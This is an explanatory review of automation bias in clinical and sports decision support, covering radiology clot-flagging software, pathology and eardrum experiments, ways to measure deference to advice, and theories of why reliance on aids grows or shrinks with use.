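# Automation bias in clinical and sports decision support, and how to test whether it grows over time

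## What automation bias is, in clinics and in sport

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, which leads to errors when the machine is wrong. Psychologists named it in the 1990s, in research on aircraft cockpits. The same concern now applies to doctors who read scans alongside image-analysis software, to club doctors and coaches who see a computed injury risk before they pick a team, and to referees and umpires whose calls a tracking system can check. The usual assurance in these jobs is that the algorithm assists and a person decides. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) quotes the World Health Organization's position that "the final decision should remain with humans". How much protection this gives depends on whether the person would notice a wrong output.

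A pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of treated ones. To find one, a radiologist searches the hundreds of cross-sectional images in a single scan for dark gaps in vessels that contrast dye should have turned white. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a hospital system where software processes every scan before the radiologist opens it. If the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays a bright orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious spot. Otherwise, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. In both cases the radiologist reads the scan and signs the report. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the orange alerts and 97% of the grey markers.

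This can lead to two kinds of error. The heat map may highlight a harmless shadow, and the radiologist reports a clot that is not there. Or the marker may be grey when there is a clot, and the radiologist misses it. The terms below separate the person's behaviour from the errors that can follow, and they also apply to team doctors and referees.

| Term | Meaning | In the clinic | In sport |
|---|---|---|---|
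| Decision aid | A system that gives a recommendation, score or alert to the person who decides | Software that flags a lung scan | A score for a player's risk of muscle injury |
| Reviewer | The person who sees the aid's output and makes the final decision | The radiologist who signs the report | The team doctor who clears the player |
| Deference | Deciding as the aid recommends, whether or not it is right | Reporting a clot on a flagged scan | Resting a player with a high score |
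| Automation bias | Using the output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence | Reporting the clot after a glance at the heat map | Resting the player without examining the leg |
| Complacency | Watching less closely because the aid is usually right | Skimming the scans with grey markers | An assistant referee watching the offside line loosely because software will check it |
| Commission error | Acting on a wrong recommendation | Giving blood thinners for a clot that does not exist | Leaving a fit player out of a final |
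| Omission error | Missing a problem because the aid did not flag it | Sending home a patient whose clot the software missed | Playing someone with a sore hamstring because the score is low |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting or discounting advice that is right | Dismissing a correct flag as a shadow | Playing someone whose high score was correct |

Automation bias is a fault in how someone reaches a decision, so it can be present even when the decision is right. A radiologist who looks only at the heat map will be correct whenever the heat map is. A careful reader can also weigh the flag along with everything else in an ambiguous scan and still be misled by it. A single commission error is therefore weak evidence of automation bias. It is more useful to compare the decision with what the same person, or a similar one, would have decided without the aid.

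### From the cockpit to the clinic

By the 1990s flight computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults as well as flying the plane. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of airline-type "glass cockpit" aircraft fly scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. They defined the bias as a mental shortcut behind both errors, in which people rely on the machine's signals instead of "vigilant information seeking and processing". Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, apply this definition to recruiters using software that scores job applicants.

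*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simpler experiment that shows the mechanism more clearly. Eighty undergraduates used a simulated flight display. They had to keep a marker on a moving target, press a button at each waypoint on a map and respond when gauges went into the red. One group had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response, while the other had only the instruments. Skitka told the aided group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map never would. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

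The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid did not announce, while students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the screen in front of them, and almost a quarter of the group followed all six. Overestimating the aid's accuracy does not explain these errors, because the group thought it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%.

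Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 more students. Adding a second crew member made no difference, nor did telling students that they must verify the aid or showing the word "Verify" on the display. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omission errors. Students earning course credit have far less at stake than a pilot or a surgeon, so these rates can't be used to estimate error rates in a hospital. Still, the null result for the second crew member gives reason to doubt that having a colleague in the room is a sufficient safeguard.

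In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley introduced terms the field still uses. They distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, meaning over-reliance, and its disuse, meaning neglect of automation that would have helped. They argued that disuse commonly follows from false alarms, which occur because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. They also described abuse, a category later writing often omits, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it. An example would be a hospital that installed flagging software and immediately halved the time allowed for each scan. Some of what looks like a reviewer's bias may therefore be caused by the workload that managers set.

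### Why deference alone is not bias

Skitka's aided students averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for the unaided students. They did better overall because the aid was right on 88 of the 100 events. On those 88, aided students were right about 94% of the time and unaided students about 82%. On the 12 events where the aid failed, aided students were right only about 47% of the time, compared with about 99% for unaided students.

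The trade-off fits in one line. If the aid is right in a share *p* of cases, the reviewer's accuracy with it is

*p* × (accuracy when the aid is right) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy when the aid is wrong).

With the students' figures, the aid improves on unaided performance as long as *p* is above roughly 80%, and its actual value was 88%. Had it been 75%, the same behaviour would have left the students worse off than having no aid. The same habit of deference can therefore improve performance with one tool and worsen it with another. The calculation assumes that people would not become warier of a worse aid, and the events on which this aid failed happened to be ones that unaided students hardly ever got wrong.

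A reviewer who is less accurate than the aid and cannot tell its good outputs from its bad ones should follow it every time, because overruling it at random only adds errors. The case for a human reviewer depends on the reviewer spotting at least some of the aid's errors. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) adopt this standard, calling reliance appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. In their terms, someone who accepts everything from an accurate system is merely complying, even though that person will score well.

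This is also why an agreement rate, on its own, cannot show bias. Suppose, for the sake of arithmetic, that one lung scan in ten contains a clot. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite pooled figures for software of this type, which catches 88% of clots and correctly clears 86% of clot-free scans. In 1,000 scans, that makes 88 correct flags and 126 false ones. Radiologists who agreed with 84% of those flags would be accepting at least 90 false alarms. If a better product caught the same share of clots but correctly cleared 99% of clot-free scans, it would raise only nine false flags, and radiologists with the same 84% agreement would be rejecting at least six real clots. The same agreement rate could therefore mean over-reliance or under-reliance, depending on how good the software is. With the grey markers, even the weaker product would be right about 98% of the time when it flagged nothing.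 Agreeing with them is nearly always correct, which makes the rare omission error hard to see in any average.

Counting correct answers also treats all mistakes as equal, even though some do more harm than others. An untreated clot can kill, whereas unnecessary blood thinners can cause bleeding, which is usually less dangerous. The stakes are lower for a club doctor, who might miss an injury risk that leads to a torn hamstring, or rest a striker who could have played.

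Medical experts show the same mixture of benefit and harm as the students. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people with pathology training to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, and to do it again two weeks later with an AI estimate beside each image. Accuracy improved overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right without AI gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This figure is close to a direct count of the harm, but it probably includes some errors the AI didn't cause, because people who repeat a visual estimate after two weeks will change some of their answers anyway. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI.

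Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the effect of seeing a number on a person's later estimate, whether or not it changes a right answer to a wrong one. The AI's figure influenced the experts' final estimates almost as much as their own earlier estimates did. Anchoring matters most for scores and percentages, because a reviewer can move part of the way towards bad advice without appearing to accept it.

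### Three arrangements of person and aid

Discussions of "AI with a human in the loop" often treat three quite different situations as one. The reviewer may see the aid's output before forming a view, after making a first judgement but before anything is final, or after the decision is made.

In the lung-clot case, the advice comes before the decision. The radiologist sees the orange alert and the scan's place in the queue before looking at the images. Injury-risk scores usually work this way too, when staff open the day's figures before speaking to the players. So does a chatbot, if the doctor types in the symptoms and asks for a diagnosis at the start. In 2019 baseball's independent Atlantic League tried a version of this with plate umpires, who heard a tracking system's ball or strike call through an earpiece and could overrule it. In all of these cases, accepting the output takes the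 least effort. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people doing a labelling task were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work.

A second opinion comes after the reviewer has committed to a first judgement. Image-reading software can work this way if it hides its marks until the radiologist has recorded a reading, and a team doctor can examine the leg before opening the risk score. Many clinicians favour this order. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, want trainee surgeons to reason independently, then see the AI recommendation, then compare the two. They fear that a trainee who starts from the recommendation will become good at checking answers without learning to produce them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, similarly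 contrasts doctors who form hypotheses before consulting the system with doctors who anchor on its output, but presents these as the two ends of a conceptual scheme, not as observed types of doctor.

The effect of the order may be less simple than that. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared physicians who made a diagnosis before consulting an AI agent with others who worked alongside it from the start. Those who diagnosed first ended up agreeing with the agent more, and the others were no less accurate. The evidence is thin, because the study had eleven physicians, with residents only in the group that worked alongside the agent. Closer agreement may also just mean that the physicians and the agent were both right. Still, the result counts against assuming that people who make a first judgement will stick to it.

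A doctor's view can also shape a chatbot's advice. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used a diagnostic chatbot that was instructed to ask, before starting its analysis, whether the clinician wanted to paste in an assessment. As the title indicates, clinicians' input can make the recommendations more accurate or more harmful. A chatbot that has already received the doctor's diagnosis is a poor source of independent confirmation, and the doctor may mistake its repetition of that diagnosis for independent agreement.

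Most experiments on appropriate reliance use the second-opinion format, in which participants record a judgement before they see the advice. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this sequential design and only four showed the advice alongside the task (some did both). Twenty of the 22 used novices. The format is convenient because researchers can see whether participants change their first judgement, but much of the software in hospitals shows its output from the start, and its users are specialists.

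Decisions are reviewed after they are made mainly in sport, although a hospital can also run signed reports through software and return the discrepancies. In football, the video assistant referee, an official who watches replays, may recommend that the referee take another look at a call that seems clearly wrong, but the referee makes the final decision. Because the adviser is a person, a referee who accepts the advice at the pitchside monitor is deferring partly to a colleague and only partly to technology. Offside decisions are more automated, because tracking software can supply the players' positions and the offside line.

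Tennis and baseball go further by making the tracking result binding when a tennis player challenges a line call, or when a major-league batter, pitcher or catcher challenges a ball or strike under the system introduced in 2026. The umpire then has no decision left to make, so cannot show automation bias at that point. Any effect on the umpire would have to appear in the original call, which they might make more or less carefully because they know a machine may correct it. Where live electronic calling has replaced line judges, as on the men's professional tennis tour since 2025, the system makes the original call too, so no person is left to defer to it.

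## How deference to advice is measured

As the lung-clot figures showed, the rate at which radiologists agree with a decision aid means little without knowing the aid's accuracy. A radiologist and an aid can also agree by coincidence. Two readers who each get 90% of yes-or-no cases right, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on 82% of cases without consulting each other. A radiologist who ignores the software would therefore still appear to follow it most of the time.

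Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported the agreement rate and eight reported the switch rate, which is the share of decisions people change after seeing advice. Neither rate accounts for whether the advice was right. Sixteen experiments reported the accuracy of final decisions, but accuracy can rise either because people have become better at spotting the aid's errors or only because they follow a good aid more often.

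### The four-cell table

It is more informative to sort cases into four groups by whether the advice was right, according to the reference standard, and whether the reviewer followed it.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment whose numbers can be used in a worked example. The researchers asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 cars from photographs and specifications, with advice from a language model on each car. Three car experts had set the reference standard, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right for 75% of them. One group of 60 saw only the model's overall verdict. A fourth group, which was given the most information, also saw the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, with a short explanation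 of each verdict.

The arrows in the table run from the first group to the fourth. The two middle columns are percentages of all trials.

| | Followed | Overridden | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right (75% of trials) | 50.8% → 58.0% | 24.2% → 17.0% | 68% → 77% |
| Advice wrong (25% of trials) | 14.1% → 16.1% | 10.9% → 8.9% | 56% → 64% |

Wrong-advice acceptance is the share of trials in the bottom row in which people followed the advice. For the first group it is 14.1 ÷ 25, or 56%, and for the fourth it is 16.1 ÷ 25, or 64%. Only a quarter of trials offered wrong advice, so a rise of 2 percentage points across all trials is a rise of 8 points in wrong-advice acceptance. The same calculation in the top row gives 68% and 77%.

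The table shows that agreement rose from 65% to 74% because people followed both correct and incorrect advice more often. Accuracy rose from 62% to 67% because most of the advice was correct. The agreement figures alone might have suggested growing automation bias, and the accuracy figures alone might have suggested that the richer display helped people think.

The table also has the least data on wrong advice. Each participant saw about four cars with wrong advice, and the experiment's four groups did not differ significantly in that row (p = 0.22). An aid that is right 95% of the time would produce far fewer such cases, so estimating precisely how often people accept wrong advice requires either very many decisions or deliberately planted errors.

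### Signal detection

Signal detection theory, which researchers developed for tasks such as spotting aircraft on a noisy radar screen, separates the ability to tell good advice from bad from a general readiness to accept it. The theory assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less convincing to the reviewer. Right advice is more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the reviewer accepts whatever passes a personal cut-off. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use the standard formulas:

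*d′* = *z*(right-advice acceptance) − *z*(wrong-advice acceptance)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(right-advice acceptance) + *z*(wrong-advice acceptance)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. *d′* measures discrimination between right and wrong advice, and is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. *c* is the position of the cut-off for accepting advice, and a negative value means a general readiness to accept it.

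With the used-car figures, *d′* rises from 0.30 in the first group to 0.38 in the fourth, while *c* falls from −0.31 to −0.56. If every trial is treated as independent, the change in *d′* is smaller than its standard error of about 0.14, but the change in *c* is more than three times its standard error. So people became more willing to accept advice while hardly improving at telling good advice from bad. If *d′* had instead risen to 1 and *c* had stayed at the first group's value, people would have followed 79% of the right advice and only 42% of the wrong advice.

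The extra deference was not necessarily a mistake. Anyone who accepted every verdict would have been right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for the fourth group. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same theory to checking AI-assisted work, defines over-reliance as a cut-off too lenient for the stakes. The right cut-off depends on how often the aid is wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is.

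The formulas also fail when a reviewer has accepted all or none of the wrong advice, because *z* is then infinite. This happens often when there are only a few errors to catch. The usual correction adds half a case to the number accepted and one to the total, so following none of four wrong recommendations counts as 0.5 ÷ 5, or 10%. This makes *z* finite, but four cases are still too few to learn much about an individual doctor.

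A more serious problem is that the used-car participants saw the advice from the start, and there was no group without it. Their *d′* therefore mixes skill at judging advice with skill at judging cars. Someone who ignored the advice and got 60% of the prices right would appear to follow 60% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, which gives a *d′* of 0.51. To isolate the effect of advice, researchers need to know what people would have decided without it.

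### First judgements and negative consultations

Researchers usually measure deference with the second-opinion format, also called a two-stage protocol. It lets them count negative consultations, in which advice leads someone to change a right first judgement to a wrong one. In a positive consultation, right advice leads someone to correct a wrong first judgement.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance only for cases in which the person and the AI would recommend different things. When they agree, the decision doesn't show whose recommendation the person followed. Berger and colleagues apply signal detection under the same restriction, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In those cases, they adopted its answer 34%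 of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong.

Those two averages give a *d′* of 0.43 and a *c* of +0.63. Discrimination is about as poor as in the used-car experiment, but *c* has the opposite sign, so these people appear inclined to reject advice, whereas the car buyers appeared inclined to accept it. The tasks differed, and so did the way cases were counted. Leaving out every case in which the person already agreed with the advice removes most of the apparent acceptance, and people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up. Values of *c* from the two kinds of study are therefore not comparable.

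Even within a single two-stage experiment, the choice of cases makes a large difference. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 primary care doctors and medical students in Sweden examined 21 pictures of children's eardrums and chose among three diagnoses. They then saw the same pictures in a new order, with suggestions from an invented AI that was right about 18 of them and wrong about three. There are eight possible combinations:

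| First diagnosis | AI suggestion | Final diagnosis | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 2,848 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 284 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 148 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 174 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 784 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 746 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 44 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 411 |

In 174 decisions, called negative consultations, people abandoned a right first diagnosis after a wrong suggestion. That is 3% of all 5,439 decisions, but 54% of the 322 in which a right first diagnosis met a wrong suggestion. Regardless of their first diagnosis, people were wrong after 75% of wrong suggestions. Hedman and colleagues report an "automation bias" of 1.2, which matches the ratio of the 174 right diagnoses overturned to the 148 kept. The pathology experiment's rate of 7% is a share of all assessments (38 of 560), like the 3% here, so it is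 not comparable with the 54%.

Studies have no settled convention for measuring deference to advice, so anyone comparing two of them has to check the denominators first. Ten of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review count any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person was already wrong. Another ten use two measures described in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025). Relative self-reliance is the share of right first judgements that people keep when the advice is wrong (46% for the eardrums), and relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first judgements that they correct when the advice is right (51%). *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the older term, over-reliance, but counts only cases in which the person's first judgement differed from the advice.

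The eardrum table also gives an idea of how many changes from a right diagnosis to a wrong one are noise. In 284 cases, 9% of those in which both the participant and the AI were right at the start, participants abandoned the right diagnosis. Wrong advice cannot explain these changes. Ordinary wavering must also account for some of the 174 negative consultations, probably more than 9%, because the three pictures with wrong suggestions were hard, and only 41% of participants' first diagnoses of them were right. With three diagnoses to choose from, a wrong final answer was also not always the one the AI had suggested.

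Researchers can also measure deference without recording first judgements, by comparing people who had advice with others who did not, as Berger and colleagues did for datasets with separate groups. Suppose 40% of unaided readers would disagree with a flag on a scan, but only 30% of readers who see the flag do. Then 10 of every 40 readers who would have disagreed now agree, an acceptance rate of 25%. This method suits software that shows its output from the start, but it gives only a net effect and cannot identify who changed their mind. Before-and-after accuracy has the same limitation. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiography students' accuracy rose by 13.0 points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 when it was wrong, but a student misled by the AI would cancel out another who happened to correct an error.

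### Weight of advice

Counting consultations works badly for scores and percentages, because someone has to decide what counts as right. Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate of the share of tumour cells as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the reference standard, 25% being the share that direct DNA sequencing requires. Under this rule, a pathologist who moves from 26% to 24% on bad advice when the true figure is 30% has gone from right to wrong, while one who moves from 90% to 40% when the true figure is 90% is still counted as right.

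Weight of advice measures the movement itself:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) ÷ (advice − initial judgement)

Suppose a team doctor puts a player's risk of re-injury at 40%, the aid gives 60% and the doctor settles on 50%. The weight given to the aid's advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.5, so the doctor moved halfway to the aid's figure. Keeping the original 40% would give a weight of 0, and adopting the aid's 60% would give 1.

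When two judges are equally accurate and independent, the rational weight is roughly 0.5, but Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way toward the advice on average. The formula doesn't account for whether the advice was good, so researchers need to calculate the weight separately for right and wrong advice. An average can also hide very different habits. If half the doctors in a group ignore the aid and half copy it, the mean weight is 0.5, the same as if every doctor moved halfway toward its advice.

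If the initial judgement and the advice are the same, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. If they are nearly the same, a small change in judgement can produce an extreme weight. A doctor who starts at 59%, sees advice of 60% and ends at 57% gets a weight of −2. Researchers often set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which hides people who moved away from the advice or overshot it. Dropping the cases where the first judgement and the advice match can also hide an effect of the advice, because advice that confirms a doctor's first guess may persuade the doctor to stop looking.

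An alternative divides the distance the reviewer moved by that distance plus the distance remaining to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it does not distinguish movement towards the advice from movement away from it. If the team doctor responded to the aid's 60% by dropping from 40% to 30%, the measure would be 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 0.25, the same as if the doctor had moved a quarter of the way towards 60%.

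Regression avoids the division by finding the combination of initial judgement and advice that best predicts the final judgement. It has trouble separating the effects of these two predictors when they are closely related, as they will be if person and aid have studied the same image. It can also overstate the weight of advice when the initial and final judgements are separate attempts at the task, as in the pathology experiment. A second attempt made without any advice would still tend towards the truth, and therefore towards a good aid's answer. This could account for part of the 0.44 weight that Rosbach and colleagues found for the AI's figure.

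### Watching how reviewers check

Process measures record the checking that comes before a decision, whereas all the measures so far start from the decision itself. The simplest is reading time, which hospital software can log from the moment a radiologist opens a scan until the report is signed. Eye-tracking cameras can show whether the radiologist searched the whole image or went straight to the highlighted spot. Software can also record whether a reviewer opened the source data, such as the training loads and old scans behind a player's injury score.

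This differs from asking people how they use an aid. *Check the box!*, a study of software that preselects job applicants, argues that earlier surveys of recruiters gave no information about how recruiters actually interacted with such systems at work. Trust questionnaires can't substitute for measuring deference either, since people can report great trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

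Process measures are ambiguous. A shorter reading may mean that the radiologist skipped part of the scan, or that the heat map spared them an unnecessary search. A team doctor who doesn't open the training data may already know it. Eye movements show where someone looked, but a person can look at a clot and fail to recognise it. These measures are evidence of automation bias mainly when less checking coincides with more errors on cases where the aid is wrong.

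Many experiments can collect little such evidence. Participants viewing the used-car display had to wait at least 20 seconds before moving on, and the eardrum pictures stayed on the screen for 30 seconds. Mishra and colleagues did not record whether people looked at the separate verdicts, so they could not distinguish people who noticed a disagreement and dismissed it from people who never saw it.

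### When the advice is silence

Omission errors are the hardest to measure. In principle they fit the four-cell table, if the absence of a flag counts as advice that nothing is wrong. But in the earlier lung-scan calculation, the software missed only 12 clots per 1,000 scans. Estimating how often radiologists also miss those clots, to within about 10 percentage points, would take roughly 100 clots that the software missed, and so more than 8,000 scans. Someone would also have to establish the right answer for the unflagged scans, which a busy department has the least reason to read again.

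Weight of advice does not help measure omission errors, because the software usually gives no number when it finds nothing. Counting negative consultations can capture an omission error if the radiologist first reports a clot and then withdraws it because the software found nothing. It cannot capture the more worrying case in which the grey marker reassures the radiologist, who then never searches properly. The two-stage protocol may even prevent that case, since it makes everyone search before they see the marker. Such an experiment could therefore find few omission errors even if they were common on the ward.

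It is also reasonable to be somewhat less vigilant when a system gives no alert. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) uses signal detection theory to show that a person working with an alerting system should have two cut-offs, reporting a problem more readily after an alert and less readily without one. Radiologists who follow this advice will miss some unflagged clots that they would have caught working alone, even if their attention never lapses. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes a study in which oncologists were reassured by the absence of a prompt on ambiguous mammograms, which could have been bias or a reasonable use of information. To tell which, researchers would need to know how reliable the absence of a prompt was and how carefully the oncologists still examined the mammograms.

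## Why deference might grow or shrink with use

A radiologist who has just started using clot-detection software doesn't know how often it is wrong. A year later, the same radiologist has seen thousands of orange alerts and grey markers and may be reading the grey-marked scans faster. The three main theories of why deference would grow are that the radiologist's attention shifts to other work, that experience shows the software is usually right, and that the radiologist's own skill declines. Deference can also shrink, for instance after the software makes an obvious mistake. Some of these changes would be sensible and others dangerous, but they can look alike in a record of decisions.

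### Attention moves to other tasks

The attention theory grew out of experiments in which people had to do several tasks at once. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants were catching far fewer of the routine's failures if its reliability was constant than if it alternated. When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently in both conditions.

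In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Automation that behaves predictably seems to need little watching, so people attend to whatever seems more urgent. If this is right, a radiologist should miss more clots that the software didn't flag on a day with a long queue than on a quiet day, even if their opinion of the software hasn't changed.

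People can also stop paying attention while they still appear to be checking. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch describe two experiments in which engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an aid named the fault, and the students could open the system's readings to verify the diagnosis before ordering a repair. Eventually the aid named the wrong fault. In the first experiment, 18 students followed the aid, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error had slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, but those who missed it had not.

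The second experiment added a questionnaire immediately after the wrong diagnosis. Of the 11 students who followed the diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary readings. Four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed it anyway.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that errors that look like complacency often come from how people make decisions under uncertainty, rather than from inattention. They also argue that how people use computer help depends on the details of each case, the person's skill and the tool's design. If a department starts receiving more ambiguous scans, its radiologists may follow the software more often without having become any less attentive.

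The attention theory suggests a remedy: handing the task back to the operator from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reports a simulation, based on networks of simple connected units, that reproduces the basic complacency effect, the benefit of intermittently returning control to the operator, and the difference between the effects of constant and changing reliability.

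### Experience shows that the aid is usually right

A reviewer can also defer more because the evidence supports it. Suppose a doctor starts with no idea of an aid's error rate, *e*, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If errors are independent, an aid with error rate *e* gives *n* correct recommendations in a row with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Weighting each possible error rate by this probability gives the doctor's new estimate:

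expected error rate = ∫ *e*(1 − *e*)ⁿ d*e* ÷ ∫ (1 − *e*)ⁿ d*e* = 1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The estimate starts at 50%, falls to 10% after eight correct recommendations and reaches 5% after 18.

Now suppose that checking a recommendation is 2% as bad as missing an error, and that a check catches any error. Checking is worthwhile as long as the expected error rate is above 2%. After 48 correct recommendations the rate is exactly 2%, so checking and not checking are equally good. After the 49th it is 1/51, or 1.96%, and the doctor stops checking.

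What the doctor has heard about the aid beforehand changes this number. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, uses a more general formula:

perceived reliability = (κ × ρ₀ + *m*) ÷ (κ + *n*)

Here ρ₀ is the reliability the user was told to expect, *m* is the number of recommendations out of *n* that proved right, and κ is the weight the user gives ρ₀, measured as a number of observed cases. The uniform prior corresponds to ρ₀ = 1/2 and κ = 2. If a manufacturer states that its aid is 95% accurate and a doctor gives that figure the weight of 20 cases, the doctor stops checking after 31 correct recommendations in a row. A doctor who gives it the weight of 200 cases is more firmly convinced that 5% of recommendations are wrong, so keeps checking until 301 in a row have been right.

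A doctor who stops checking an aid's recommendations also stops finding its errors. Suppose an aid is wrong 3% of the time, which is often enough to make checking worthwhile. About 22% of doctors would still see 49 correct recommendations in a row and stop checking at the first opportunity, and others would stop later. None of them would find out from their own checks that they had stopped too soon. If a software update then doubled the error rate, the doctors who stopped after 49 recommendations would still estimate it at 1/51.

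The doctor's estimate of the error rate could even keep falling. A doctor who counts every unchecked recommendation as correct unless somebody complains would, after another 450 cases, put the rate at 1/501, or 0.2%. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) includes a similar bias in a simulation of 400 users who can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. Verifying an answer shows users how good it was, while using it unverified leaves them with a vaguer and more favourable impression. Biswas also let the simulated users see whether their colleagues were checking. When seeing unchecked use made them more willing to skip checks themselves, an index of over-reliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. When they learned from colleagues' experience without becoming more willing to skip checks, the average barely changed. These figures depend on how much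 influence Biswas assumed colleagues have, so they can't predict what would happen in a radiology department.

The stopping rule is also short-sighted because it accounts only for the current case. Someone who expects to use the aid for years has a reason to keep checking past the 49th recommendation, since each check also informs later decisions. If the aid got worse, spot checks would be enough to make the user reconsider whether to rely on it.

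Otherwise the correction has to come from outside, and a study of chatbots suggests that people rely heavily on such feedback to learn whether an assistant deserves their trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed science and logic questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first experiment, students learned the right answer after each conversation. Over four conversations, the share of disagreeing students persuaded by an always-right assistant rose from 80% to 95%, while the share persuaded by an always-wrong one fell from 56% to 35%. When students received no feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one.

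In four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that reliance tended to start high and fall when people saw errors, with less sign of trust building up from a low level. Under the uniform prior, by contrast, a new user expects half of all recommendations to be wrong. If doctors already trust a new aid when they first use it, they could defer too much from the first day and show little increase afterwards. However, the students were choosing between two answers to puzzles they found hard, and the assistant was trying to persuade them, so doctors may well be more discerning about their own specialty.

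The feedback that clinics and sports clubs get is often one-sided. If a team doctor clears a player because of a low risk score and the player then tears a hamstring, the doctor finds out, but if the doctor rests a player because of a high score, nobody learns whether the player would have been fine. The doctor will therefore learn much more about the aid's missed injuries than about its false alarms.

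Learning can also make a reviewer better at using the aid. A radiologist might notice that the software often mistakes a particular kind of shadow for a clot, then check those flags more closely and accept others more readily. The radiologist would then accept more right advice and less wrong advice, which would increase *d′*. A doctor who learns only the aid's overall error rate will accept more of both, which shifts only the cut-off.

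The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues tested whether a longer run of correct advice leads to more commission errors. Of the students who had not seen the aid fail, half received five correct diagnoses before the wrong one and half received 20. Under the uniform prior, the aid's expected error rate would be 14% for the first group and under 5% for the second, so the second group should have been more easily misled. Six of the 22 students followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The groups were too small for this difference to mean much, but there was no sign that commission errors increased with a longer run of correct advice.

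The students also did not check significantly less of the essential information as that session went on. In the first experiment, students' checking became more efficient, as they gradually opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential but kept opening more than 90% of those they needed. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that the process they compressed into a few hours in both experiments usually takes months or years at work. They also trained the students to verify the aid, which a busy hospital may not do with its staff.

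### Skill declines without practice

Someone who has stopped checking may also lose the ability to check. Trattner cites a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot later did worse on an unaided exam than students who had practised without one. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem.

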